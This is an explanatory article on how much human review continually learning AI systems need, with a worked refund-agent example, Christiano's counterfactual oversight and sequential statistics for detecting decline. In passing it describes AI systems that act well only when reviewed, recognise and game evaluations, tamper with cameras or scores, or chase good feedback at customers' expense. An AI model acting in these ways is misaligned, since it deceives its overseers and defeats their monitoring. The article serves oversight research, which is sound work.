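# How much human review deployed learning systems need, and how that review changes what they learn

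## Learning after release, and where human review enters

A deployed learning system is an AI system that its operator keeps updating after release, continuously or in frequent batches, with data from the system's use. One example is a customer-service agent that its owner retrains every week on the previous week's conversations. Such systems are hard to supervise because they keep changing after the tests done before release. One remedy is human review, in which people judge a portion of the system's actions for as long as it runs and record each judgement as a label, such as "acceptable" or "failure". How large that portion should be, and whether it should include actions that look perfectly safe, depends partly on statistics and partly on cost. These decisions are complicated by the fact that the labels usually go back into training, so reviewers also influence what the system learns.

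### Why a test result goes out of date

Most large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn nothing from the people who use them. A developer trains the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, then fixes those weights, tests the result and releases it. Fazl Barez of Oxford summarises this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Freezing the weights guarantees that users get the same model the evaluators tested. Developers do release new versions, but each can be tested separately. A released model's benchmark report, red-team review (a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour) and any outside sign-off also depend on the weights staying fixed because, as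 Liu, Lu and colleagues point out in *In-Cell Learning* (2026), each refers to one exact set of weights.

Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what happens when a model's weights change during use. Before release, evaluators establish that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights shift a little whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Over six months it serves security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Many other users push back when it refuses a request, most of them honest professionals or merely annoyed, so an update rule that favours satisfied users gradually lowers its threshold for complying. Although nobody has attacked CodeBot, the evaluation "described a model that no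 longer exists".

Repeating the tests is of limited help. CodeBot might learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of an evaluator's questions and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests. If the tests run all the time, they can also end up in the training data, so that the model gets better at passing them without becoming safer. Both risks are reasons to look at what the system does with real users.

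CodeBot is a thought experiment, and Barez gives no measurements, but some exist. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) took open models that had gone through self-training, in which a model produces its own practice tasks and learns from attempting them, and compared them with the originals on standard safety tests. Every self-trained model scored worse. When the group ran one such procedure for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, its safety declined gradually. The models practised on coding and planning tasks with no one reviewing the results, so the experiment shows that further training can make a model less safe but gives little idea of how fast a supervised product would change. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that malicious users can also make a system less safe by feeding it poisoned data.

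In January 2026 Barez thought that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and was still some way off. Half a year later, *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) still described fixed weights as normal for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks as well as converse. Some narrower products already learn after release. The coding company Cursor retrains a model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

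Updates of that kind come in batches, and a developer can run a set of tests before releasing each one, as Cursor does. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, reserve the term "continual learning" for adaptation that happens automatically, which excludes ordinary new releases. They regard full testing after every step as ideal but infeasible once a system adapts often and separately for each user. The distinction between batches and automatic adaptation matters less for human review, because last month's test results describe an outdated system whether updates arrive weekly or continuously. A quick set of tests before each batch covers only the situations its makers thought of.

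### Memory and documents

Systems can also retain what they learn outside their weights. A chatbot that remembers a user's name has usually written it to a store outside the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude's apparent memory is a separate database, which it consults much as it would a link or an attached file. Document retrieval is similar. Before answering, the system searches a collection of texts, such as a company's refund policy, and gives the model the relevant passages. Pacchiardi and colleagues rank types of adaptation by how long they last. A frozen system retains nothing between queries. In-context learning lasts for a single session, storage-based learning persists in the external store, and parameter-based learning changes the system's weights or other settings.

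The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay excludes memory and retrieval from the problem, largely because they are easy to undo. An operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights reliably. That is a good reason to treat the cases differently once something has gone wrong, but a much weaker reason to think that a test result still holds as memory accumulates, since memory is meant to change what the system does. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such memory, gave a model with fixed weights a store of written lessons and tested it on 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each. When the model was told only whether each attempt was right or wrong, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent that could search the bank's policy documents but retained nothing between attempts. When it received a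 correction after each failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of the same agent.

Memory can also carry bad lessons. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, and then gave the agent a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had earned good feedback before, at the expense of the customer or the business. In one example, a service agent whose history links refunds with warm feedback offers refunds that nobody requested. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often this happens in commerce. The cases do show that an agent's behaviour can go wrong while its weights stay the same, so comparing its model file with the tested version would not reveal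 the problem. The definition of a deployed learning system should therefore depend on whether its behaviour changes, wherever the change is stored.

### The review loop

Stripped down, the cycle in which such a system learns under human review has five steps.

1. The system acts: it answers a customer, pays a refund, edits a file.
2. An automatic monitor, which may be a list of rules or a second AI model, checks the action and flags it if it looks suspicious.
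3. The operator, or a rule that the operator has set, picks some actions for review.
4. A reviewer judges each of these, and the operator stores the label.
5. The operator updates the system from the labels, and usually from other traces of use as well. The changed system goes back to step 1.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a working loop of roughly this kind at Airbnb. A model drafts two replies to a customer's message. A support worker picks the better one, records whether they adopted it and why, scores the documents the model drew on and notes any that were missing. Human experts and a language model check those labels against the conversation. The company then filters the labels, retrains the models, tests them on a curated set and deploys them. One filter removed 34.5% of the examples meant for the reply-writing model. In the pilot, 40 staff labelled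 more than 5,000 cases, about eleven a day each, and the time between updates fell from three months to weeks.

Airbnb's model only made suggestions, and a staff member read them before the customer got a reply. Step 3 becomes the difficult step when a system acts on its own and produces more output than any staff could read.

### Approval, later review and monitoring

A reviewer can judge an action before or after it takes effect. When approval is required, the action waits until someone agrees to it, as when a refund needs sign-off before it is sent. In later review, the action runs first and someone examines the record afterwards. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, class approval as control, which operates before or during an action and aims to prevent failures. They class later review as oversight, which mostly detects and repairs failures and creates incentives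 to avoid future ones. Approval is the stronger safeguard for a single action, but it takes time, and some systems act too fast for it. Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision may end up approving it as a formality.

Reviewing a learning system's action afterwards can also improve its later actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, as when a developer watches for drift across many cases and eventually retrains the system. A review that comes too late to stop one bad refund can still prevent many later ones if the reviewer's label reaches somebody who can change the system.

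Automatic monitoring involves no human judgement until it raises a flag, which is only a guess that a reviewer may confirm or overturn. Its great advantage is its low cost, which lets software check every action when people cannot. It also has a version of the freezing problem, because developers calibrate their monitors on the system as released. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such a monitor may flag inputs that the system has since learned to handle, or miss kinds of failure that emerged only after release.

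### Measuring and training

An operator can use labels to estimate how often the system fails, or to train it to fail less. A fresh label can be used to measure the version that took the action. But once the operator trains on that label, the new version's performance on the same case shows how well it learned the correction, which is a poor guide to how it handles cases that nobody corrected. Developers therefore hold some reviews out of training and use them only to measure the system. Zhao and colleagues split their labels by time, with 90% for training and 10% for evaluation. Held-out reviews take up the same limited staff hours as all the others.

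### The refund agent

Suppose an online retailer runs an AI agent that handles refund requests, and updates it every week using the previous week's records and labels. The agent takes 1,000,000 actions a week, each a decision to pay, refuse or ask for more evidence. A failure is a decision that breaks the retailer's policy, such as paying a refund that isn't owed. The monitor flags 10,000 actions a week, of which 20% are failures. Of the 990,000 it doesn't flag, 0.1% are failures. The retailer's staff can review 2,000 actions a week.

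| | Actions per week | Failure rate | Failures | Failures found if all 2,000 reviews go here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 | about 2 |
| All actions | 1,000,000 | about 0.3% | 2,990 | about 6 |

The last column assumes that staff draw the actions by chance from the row in question and that reviewers never make a mistake.

About one unflagged action in a thousand is a failure, and a flagged action is 200 times as likely to be one. But there are 99 unflagged actions for every flagged one, so the monitor misses 990 of the 2,990 failures, or 33%.

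Two thousand reviews cover one action in 500, and reviewing every flagged action would take five times the staff. If the aim is to catch as many failures as possible this week, all the reviews should go to flagged actions, where they would find 400 failures, compared with two among unflagged actions. However, the retailer does not have the table. It can count the flags and review flagged actions to see how many of those were failures. But it can learn the 0.1% failure rate among unflagged actions only by reviewing some of them, and that rate may change after the next update. The retailer therefore has to decide how to split the 2,000 reviews between the 10,000 flagged actions and the 990,000 unflagged ones, and how many of the resulting labels to keep out of training.

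## Why review a random share of actions that look safe

Reviewing an unflagged refund decision is far less likely to reveal a failure than reviewing a flagged one, so spending any reviews on unflagged actions needs a justification. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave one in a series of blog posts. He described a scheme, which he called counterfactual oversight, by which people might supervise a system that makes far more decisions than they could check. He had in mind future AI as capable as people, but the statistical core of his argument also applies to a refund agent.

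### Counterfactual oversight

An autonomous system can run without supervision, follow a person's instructions, or act while somebody watches and overrides it when necessary. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano adds another arrangement, in which the system does what it predicts a person would have told it to do and rarely asks them. Each decision has four steps.

1. The system reaches a point where it needs human feedback on a possible action.
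2. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000.
3. On heads, it sends the case and its context to a person, who may reply long after the decision. On tails, it asks nobody.
4. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if it had landed heads, and acts on that prediction.

The feedback in step 4 is counterfactual because people almost never give it. The few real replies give the system something concrete to predict and data to learn from.

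When the system asks for review this rarely, it can act at its own speed while the reviewer takes as long as each case needs. At 0.001%, the refund agent would refer ten decisions a week, so two full-time employees could split them and spend a whole working day on each. In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano lists ways to use the extra time, such as waiting to see how an action turns out, comparing it with alternatives, or having a second AI system look for flaws in it. Someone reviewing a refund could wait for the returned parcel to reach the warehouse, then open it.

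The scheme is closer to ordinary machine learning than its name suggests. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes it as labelling a random subset of live cases and training on them continuously. Instead of building a coin flip into the agent, the retailer could use a script to draw actions at random from each week's log, with much the same effect. Training on the labels would push the agent towards decisions that reviewers approve.

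### Why a random draw represents the rest

Christiano names two well-known weaknesses of training a system only on labelled examples collected before release. The examples become less relevant as the world changes, and they contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose nearly every claim for broken headphones in the refund agent's training data was honest. The agent may learn to pay such claims without evidence, which will stop working once fraudsters notice. Random review of live actions helps with both problems, because any action may become a training example and the actions to review are chosen after the agent has decided.

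The reason is a short calculation. Let b be the review probability, the same for every action, and let x stand for everything about an action, including features that nobody recorded. By Bayes' rule,

P(x | reviewed) = P(reviewed | x) × P(x) / P(reviewed) = b × P(x) / b = P(x).

Because the reviewed actions are chosen at random, they have the same mix of features and the same failure rate as the actions they were drawn from, apart from chance variation. This is true even if nobody knows beforehand which features matter.

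If staff review only flagged actions, P(reviewed | x) is zero for every action the monitor doesn't flag. Suppose an update leads the agent to accept edited photographs as proof of damage, and the monitor doesn't examine photographs. Unflagged failures might rise from 990 to 10,000 a week while the failure rate among flagged actions stays at 20%. Reviewers wouldn't notice the change, even if the retailer hired enough of them to check every flagged action. If they also reviewed 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions each week, they would find about 20 failures, up from two before the update.

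Training cases and live cases can also differ in something as trivial as the date. In *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano imagines a system that trains each morning on cases from earlier days and then works for the rest of the day, so every live case has a date that no training case had. He considers adding a second model to reject live cases that clearly differ from the training data, but it would reject any case that contains a calendar, because the date would be new. A new date is harmless in itself, but other changes that come with it may not be, such as customers starting to use AI tools to write their claims. Drawing reviews from the live cases puts today's date, and any changes that came with it, into both the training cases and the live cases.

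### What the argument assumes

A representative sample is not yet a safe system. To get from one to the other, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system cannot predict which actions people will review.
2. The reviewer can tell whether an action was acceptable.
3. Training on the labels really does produce good behaviour in the reviewed cases.
4. No single unreviewed action does irreparable harm.

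#### An unpredictable draw

If the agent could tell which decisions people would review, it could behave well in those and badly elsewhere, and the sample would make its behavior look better than it is. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to prevent this. A more likely problem is that reviewers work only on weekdays, read only English or skip long conversations, which leaves some actions with no chance of review. If labels come only from weekday cases, training corrects only what the agent does in cases like those, even if the agent isn't trying to evade review. When a reviewer has to approve an action before it takes effect, the wait may reveal that the action was selected, so the random selection should happen after the agent has settled on its decision.

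An operator can fix most of this with little effort by drawing the sample from the complete log and comparing the two by day, language and length. However, a sample can't include situations that haven't happened yet. If an agent would mishandle its first product recall, samples taken before the recall won't show it.

#### A reviewer who can judge

Christiano argues that when a system predicts people very well, any failure is either a wrong prediction or a failure that human oversight would also have allowed. Reviewing more actions doesn't prevent the second kind. If a forged receipt fools the reviewers, the agent learns that forged receipts are acceptable, whether they review 0.2% of the actions that look safe or all of them.

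For refunds the ceiling is fairly high, because reviewers can check a written policy and an order record. It may be much lower for systems whose work is hard to follow. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that chooses actions whose predicted results look good on camera, including some that tamper with the cameras. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) concludes that a person alone cannot judge a powerful system, and that the judge should be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system being trained.

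Waiting for results makes judging easier, but a longer delay makes it more likely that the plan with the best score will be one that interferes with the scoring, for instance by replacing the reviewer with a more agreeable one. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) restates Christiano's scheme and stresses a different safeguard, that whoever produces the label should not be influenced by the system's output. A refund reviewer could follow that rule by deciding the case from the order record before looking at what the agent did.

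#### Training that works

Random review doesn't by itself improve a system's behavior. If 5% of the sampled actions are failures, then about 5% of the others are too, and the operator learns that the system is bad. Christiano's guarantee is only that a system that behaves well on the reviewed cases will behave well on the rest, so something else has to make it behave well.

*Online guarantees and AI control* describes a standard way to judge a learner in learning theory. Over any sequence of cases, the learner's total score must come close to that of the best fixed rule in some comparison group. The gap between the two totals is called regret. A learner can have low regret and still get the important cases wrong. Christiano imagines a predictor that answers wrongly whenever a decision is important, but makes up the lost score by beating people at some trivial detail. He calls this behaviour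 very unnatural, and it probably is, but a milder version is ordinary. If a refund agent handled a million claims and got only the thousand most expensive ones wrong, its failure rate would be 0.1%, and 2,000 random reviews would include about two of those errors.

Learning from rare random reviews can also be extremely slow. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, a system answers 100,000 questions a day and a person checks one at random. A day is bad if any answer is unacceptable. Christiano measures errors in bits, a unit for how badly a prediction missed, and assumes that each bad day involves at least one bit of avoidable error. He also assumes that the learner's avoidable errors on checked questions total at most ten bits, however long it runs. Because the checked question accounts for, on average, only 1/100,000 of a bad day's error, those ten bits can last for 1,000,000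 bad days, or more than 2,700 years. This is a worst case under a harsh standard, but it shows that a representative random sample can still be too small to correct rare errors in a useful time.

Even if a model behaves well in every reviewed case, reviewers can't be sure why. In the discussion below the 2019 post, Dai compares a model that tries to be accurate with one that tries to get a good recorded score by any means. The two behave identically until there is a chance to tamper with the score, so reviewers can't tell them apart by their actions before then.

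#### Repeated failures and single disasters

Suppose the agent keeps making the same kind of mistake, and each occurrence has an independent chance b of review. The probability that the first m occurrences all escape review is (1 − b)^m. The average number of occurrences up to and including the first one reviewed is 1/b. If the retailer spread its 2,000 weekly reviews at random over all 1,000,000 actions, b would be 0.2% and this average would be 500.

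| Share under random review | Average occurrences up to the first one reviewed | Chance that 1,000 occurrences all escape | Chance that a single action escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 99% | 99.999% |
| 0.2% | 500 | 14% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.004% | 99% |

At a review rate of 0.2%, a mistake that costs $40 each time will have cost about $20,000, on average, by the time a reviewer first sees it. If it happens 100 times a week, that takes about five weeks, and the losses continue until an update corrects the agent. A large retailer could absorb this loss. But if the agent has access to a tool for bulk refunds, it might one day refund every order of the past year. That action would have a 99.8% chance of escaping review, and if review happens only afterwards, selecting it would not recover the money. Raising the rate to 1% would cut the average loss before the repeated mistake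 is first reviewed to about $4,000, but the bulk refund would still have a 99% chance of escaping review.

Christiano gives the fourth premise an exact form in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. His formal version uses three quantities:

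- ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the final outcome, provided the system behaves well from then on.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from a given case.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The aim is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a system that does what its overseers want, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Four times as many decisions then allow only twice the total loss, so the average loss per decision falls. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before it is retrained, is small compared with everything at stake. The retailer can lower ρ by capping what the agent may pay and lower k by updating it more often. The bound applies when every decision provides a training signal. If people review only a random share b of decisions, the bound can grow by a factor of up to 1/b.

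Theorists can prove such bounds for learning problems with a convex loss, where improving step by step leads to the best solution, but usually not for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks and considers the experiments he knows of broadly consistent with that. He also doesn't think low stakes make a situation safe. When people don't understand a system's actions, "the situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces", each too small to alarm anyone. More sampling would not help then, because the problem is the reviewer's judgement.

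The argument for random review fails when one action can do irreparable harm. Most formal guarantees for learning algorithms fail then too, because they assume that every mistake is recoverable, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* proposes judging actions at an earlier stage. A second AI system invents situations meant to provoke a disaster, a judge inspects what the first system does in them, and every disaster becomes a training example with a penalty. This repeats until the second system fails to provoke a disaster in a set number of attempts. Christiano sees serious problems with this method and doubts that it can work alone. One problem is that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, as ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains.

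ARC now hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's internal workings, without first seeing an example. A staff member's overview of ARC's research describes an efficient method for simple networks, whose accuracy is measured as an average over possible settings of the networks' weights. It reports very little work so far on realistic inputs. In the meantime, operators have cruder options. They can require approval for every action of a dangerous kind or take the bulk-refund tool away from the agent.

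### Why the share should stay above zero

Christiano gives two reasons to keep reviewing some actions even when a system predicts its reviewers well. One is that reviewers need practice, since a person who steps in once a century will have forgotten what the job is. He regards this as a very weak requirement, because it applies to the person and not to each machine. One reviewer could stay in practice by judging a few decisions a day from a warehouse with thousands of machines.

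The second reason is that reviews provide training data, which weaker systems need more. A sophisticated AI that hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" can infer that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, so it needs few direct examples. For a weak system, regular consultation may be the only way to learn what the reviewer wants, although many similar systems can share the data. *Synthesizing training data* adds that a system can adapt quickly to new circumstances only if reviews are frequent. If reviewers checked 0.001% of the refund agent's actions, it would on average face a new kind of fraud 100,000 times before a reviewer saw one case.

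Christiano expects the full procedure to be "overkill" in most cases and recommends whatever takes the least effort, such as occasionally gathering fresh training data and keeping it similar to live cases. He even suggests that ordinary training and testing may turn out to be enough, without involving a person at random. He values the full procedure mainly as proof that a robust solution exists that takes fairly little effort.

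These concessions are about how to train a system well, and they matter less when the operator wants to measure it. If the retailer picks unflagged actions for review by anything other than chance, its estimate of their failure rate depends on the unreviewed ones being similar. Measurement is therefore a stronger reason to keep reviewing a random share than either of Christiano's two. None of the three reasons determines how large the share should be, and the 0.001% is only an illustration.

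### The case for reviewing only suspicious actions

Random reviews find few failures in a good system, and fewer as the refund agent improves. If only one unflagged action in 100,000 were a failure, 2,000 random reviews a week would find about one failure a year. The other 104,000 or so reviews would confirm correct decisions, which teaches the agent little. Meanwhile, flagged failures that the same staff could have caught would harm customers and the business.

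Christiano's own work supports this objection. In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, he distinguishes the danger of a few errors with catastrophic results from the danger of a steady stream of errors in situations that people rarely or never check. He considers the steady stream more important and would ideally address it by asking for feedback on the most informative cases. For example, if a predictor is evenly split between two theories of what its reviewers want, and the theories disagree in only a handful of situations, reviewing one of those situations is enough to decide between them, while random reviews could miss them all for years.

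Those situations are hard to find. If the system keeps an explicit list of theories and at least one in a thousand of them is good, reviewers can choose the case the theories disagree on most. Known methods then limit the number of bad days to 1,000, compared with 1,000,000 if reviewers choose cases at random. A large neural network keeps no such list. Asking it to flag its own poor answers doesn't solve the problem either, because a poor answer may mean that the question was hard or that the network has more to learn, and Christiano knows of no general way to tell which.

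A monitor's flags are a guess about where the failures are. Reviewing only flagged actions can show that many flags are false alarms, but it can't show what the monitor misses. If these reviews start finding fewer failures, the agent may have improved, or its failures may have shifted to actions the monitor doesn't flag. Reviewers can tell which only by checking unflagged actions, so these are worth checking even when nearly all turn out to be fine.

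The retailer can also split its reviews between flagged and unflagged actions. If it moved 200 of its 2,000 reviews from flagged actions to randomly drawn unflagged ones, it would catch 360 flagged failures a week instead of 400. In a normal week, it would probably find no failures among the 200 unflagged actions. But if an update raised the unflagged failure rate to 2%, it would find about four in the first week.

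*Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, which develops an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, formalizes such a mixture. Each action is separately and randomly selected for checking, with a probability that rises with the estimated risk of catastrophe, reaches 100% for the riskiest actions, and never falls below a base rate, γ, however safe the action looks. The system learns only from the checks, and the possible error in what it learns from a single check grows in proportion to 1/γ, so the guarantee disappears if the base rate is zero. In this model, a checked action earns no reward and does no harm, so the check is more like approval beforehand than review afterwards.

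The proof requires risk estimates that are never too low and not too high overall, and at least one option that is always safe. A refund agent has such an option because it can pass the case to a member of staff, but a self-driving car in traffic may not. Good risk estimates would be hard to get in either case. According to the post, they would probably require a lot of data, perhaps with labels from people.

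## What a given amount of review detects, and how soon

To decide how many random reviews to do, the retailer needs to know what a given number would reveal. Simple probability gives the answer while the refund agent's failure rate stays the same. Once updates change that rate, the retailer also has to consider how long detection takes, because labels arrive slowly and it has to tell a real decline in performance from bad luck.

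### A failure rate that stays the same

Let p be the failure rate among unflagged actions, and n the number of them that staff draw at random and review. Each drawn action is acceptable with probability 1 − p, so all n are acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that staff find at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At the refund agent's failure rate of 0.1%, 500 reviews a week have a 39% chance of finding at least one failure. In about three weeks out of five, staff would find nothing wrong, although 990 failures went through. The real chance of finding a failure is lower, because the formula assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they are shown.

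The retailer can use the same formula to find an upper bound on the failure rate when a sample contains no failures. Suppose 500 reviews find none. Solving (1 − p)^500 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.6%, so an agent with a higher failure rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. The retailer can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.6%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound for any large sample of n reviews with no failures is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial has had a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound is about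 4.6/n.

| Random reviews of unflagged actions | Chance of finding a failure if the rate is 0.1% | Highest rate a clean result leaves open | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.5% | 14,850 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% | 5,940 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 0.15% | 1,485 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 990 |
| 3,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.0001% | about 1 |

A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean reviews, or a week and a half of the staff's entire capacity. A bound of one in a million takes 3,000,000, which would take the same staff 29 years. Even if the retailer hired enough people to review every unflagged action, reaching that number would take three weeks, and the agent would have changed in the meantime.

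The sample must also contain no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, 3,000 reviews will contain three failures on average, and there is only a 5% chance that they will contain none. For a 95% chance of no failures, the true rate must be about one in 58,000. Requiring 3,000 reviews without a failure will therefore reject many agents whose failure rates are well below the 0.1% limit.

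When reviewers do find failures, a similar calculation gives a range for the failure rate. Two failures in 2,000 reviews, the typical result for the refund agent, are compatible with any rate from about 0.02% to 0.31% at 90% confidence, or 180 to 3,100 failures a week. Even with a full week of reviews, the staff cannot reliably distinguish an agent that fails 500 times a week from one that fails 2,000 times.

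Some operators count clean reviews to decide when an agent may stop asking for approval. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact formula to this practice and finds that after ten clean reviews, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. It also warns that a low failure rate per action can still mean many failures overall. At a rate of 0.5%, an agent taking 1,000 unattended actions would fail five times on average and have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. The paper adds that a reviewer who rejects bad actions can make an agent's record look clean, so the agent may fail more often once it works alone. Reviewing a random sample of actions afterward avoids this problem, because nobody has corrected those actions beforehand.

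Failure rates are harder to bound when a system keeps learning, because it changes while the reviews accumulate. At 200 random reviews a week, the retailer would need 15 weeks to collect 3,000, and the agent would be updated 14 times along the way. If reviewers found no failures in the 3,000, that result would bound the average failure rate across 15 versions. The newest version would have only 200 reviews, too few to rule out a failure rate of 1.5%.

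### Repeated checks and false alarms

One way to catch a bad update is to compare each week's failures with a limit. If the retailer sets the limit so that a healthy agent exceeds it in 5% of weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weeks is 93%.

Checking more often produces more false alarms when the check is an ordinary statistical test. Such tests usually rely on a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing is wrong. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking a p-value as data arrive is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured this effect in the common industry practice of rerunning an ordinary test on a moving window after every new observation. The test raised an alarm in 75% of data streams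 in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

Anytime-valid tests solve the problem by keeping their false-alarm guarantee however often anyone looks. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on every review, winning when the reviewer finds a failure. Let τ be the highest failure rate that the retailer tolerates, and let L be 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable action. Each review multiplies the gambler's money by

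1 + λ(L − τ),

where λ, a number between 0 and 1/τ, sets the size of the bet. If the true failure rate is τ or lower, this factor averages at most 1, so no way of choosing bets from past results can make money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the money has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α dollars. An alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

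Suppose the retailer tolerates a failure rate of 0.2% and tunes the bets to catch a rise to 1%. Each failure multiplies the money by 5, and each acceptable action shrinks it by 0.8%. Three failures in the first 200 reviews would turn $1 into about $26 and set off the alarm. Two failures would set it off only if they came very early.

After the system has performed well for a long time, this gambler has almost no money left and is slow to detect a change. Change detectors therefore top the money back up to $1 whenever it falls below that, which weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If the alarm goes off at A dollars, the chance of a false alarm within the first m reviews is at most m/A, a limit that grows with each review. To keep that limit at 5% over a year of 10,400 reviews (200 a week), A has to be 208,000.

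*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay, and lists responses an alarm might trigger, from human review to suspending a feature. It also notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn. If the refund agent improved until its unflagged failure rate was 0.01%, that rate could then rise tenfold, to 0.1%, and still be only half the retailer's limit of 0.2%. To detect such a decline, an operator has to lower the limit as the system improves.

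### How long a decline goes unnoticed

A good test still needs labels. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves a limit on how fast any monitor can be if it decides which actions to review on the basis of past labels alone. When the failure rate jumps from a safe level to a harmful one, the delay before the alarm is at least about

log A / h(r) + 1/b.

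The symbols have these meanings:

- The delay is the average number of actions from the change to the alarm, for the most unfavourable moment at which the change could come.
- r is the failure rate after the change, and τ is the tolerated limit, with r above τ.
- A sets the strictness about false alarms. The chance of one within the first m actions must be at most m/A. The logarithm is the natural one.
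- h(r) = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ)). This is the average evidence that one label provides for a failure rate of r as opposed to τ.
- b is the average share of actions that the operator reviews while the system is safe.

The first term accounts for gathering enough evidence. In the gambling picture, the logarithm of the money grows by at most h(r) per label on average, so reaching A dollars takes about log A / h(r) labels. The second term is the wait for the next label. If staff review every hundredth action and the system gets worse just after a review, the next 99 actions provide no labels.

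Cao's proof compares the system that has become worse with a hypothetical safe one that looks identical until the first review after the change. No monitor can distinguish the two before that review, and it still has to gather evidence afterwards, so the two delays add up. The result holds in the limit as false-alarm control becomes stricter and reviews become scarcer, either with b shrinking in proportion to 1/log A or with A at least b^−5. Cao leaves open whether any monitor that uses only labels can detect the change as fast as the bound allows.

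After the update that led the refund agent to accept edited photographs, about 1% of unflagged actions were failures. With a tolerated limit of 0.2%, h(r) is 0.0081. To keep the chance of a false alarm within 5% over a year's 51 million unflagged actions, A must be about one billion, so log A is 20.7. The evidence term is then about 2,550 actions. If staff review 200 unflagged actions a week, b is one in 4,950, and the wait adds 4,950 actions. The total is 7,500 actions, which the agent completes in about 76 minutes.

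This is a first-order guide to the scale of the delay, and the real delay could be very different. One of the smaller terms the formula leaves out is about 1,100 actions here. More importantly, b limits reviews only while the system is safe. The bound allows staff to start reviewing every action as soon as one label looks bad, which here would mean 2,550 reviews in half an hour, more than the retailer's staff can do in a week.

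If the retailer sticks to a fixed number of random reviews, evidence accumulates far more slowly. The retailer needs about log A / h(r) reviews, however many weeks those take. The next table applies this formula to the refund agent, with a limit of 0.2% and A set so that the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% per year of reviews.

| Unflagged failure rate after the change | Evidence per review, h(r) | Weeks to an alarm at 200 reviews a week | Weeks at 2,000 reviews a week |
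|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.0002 | about 280 | about 34 |
| 1% | 0.0081 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| 2% | 0.028 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

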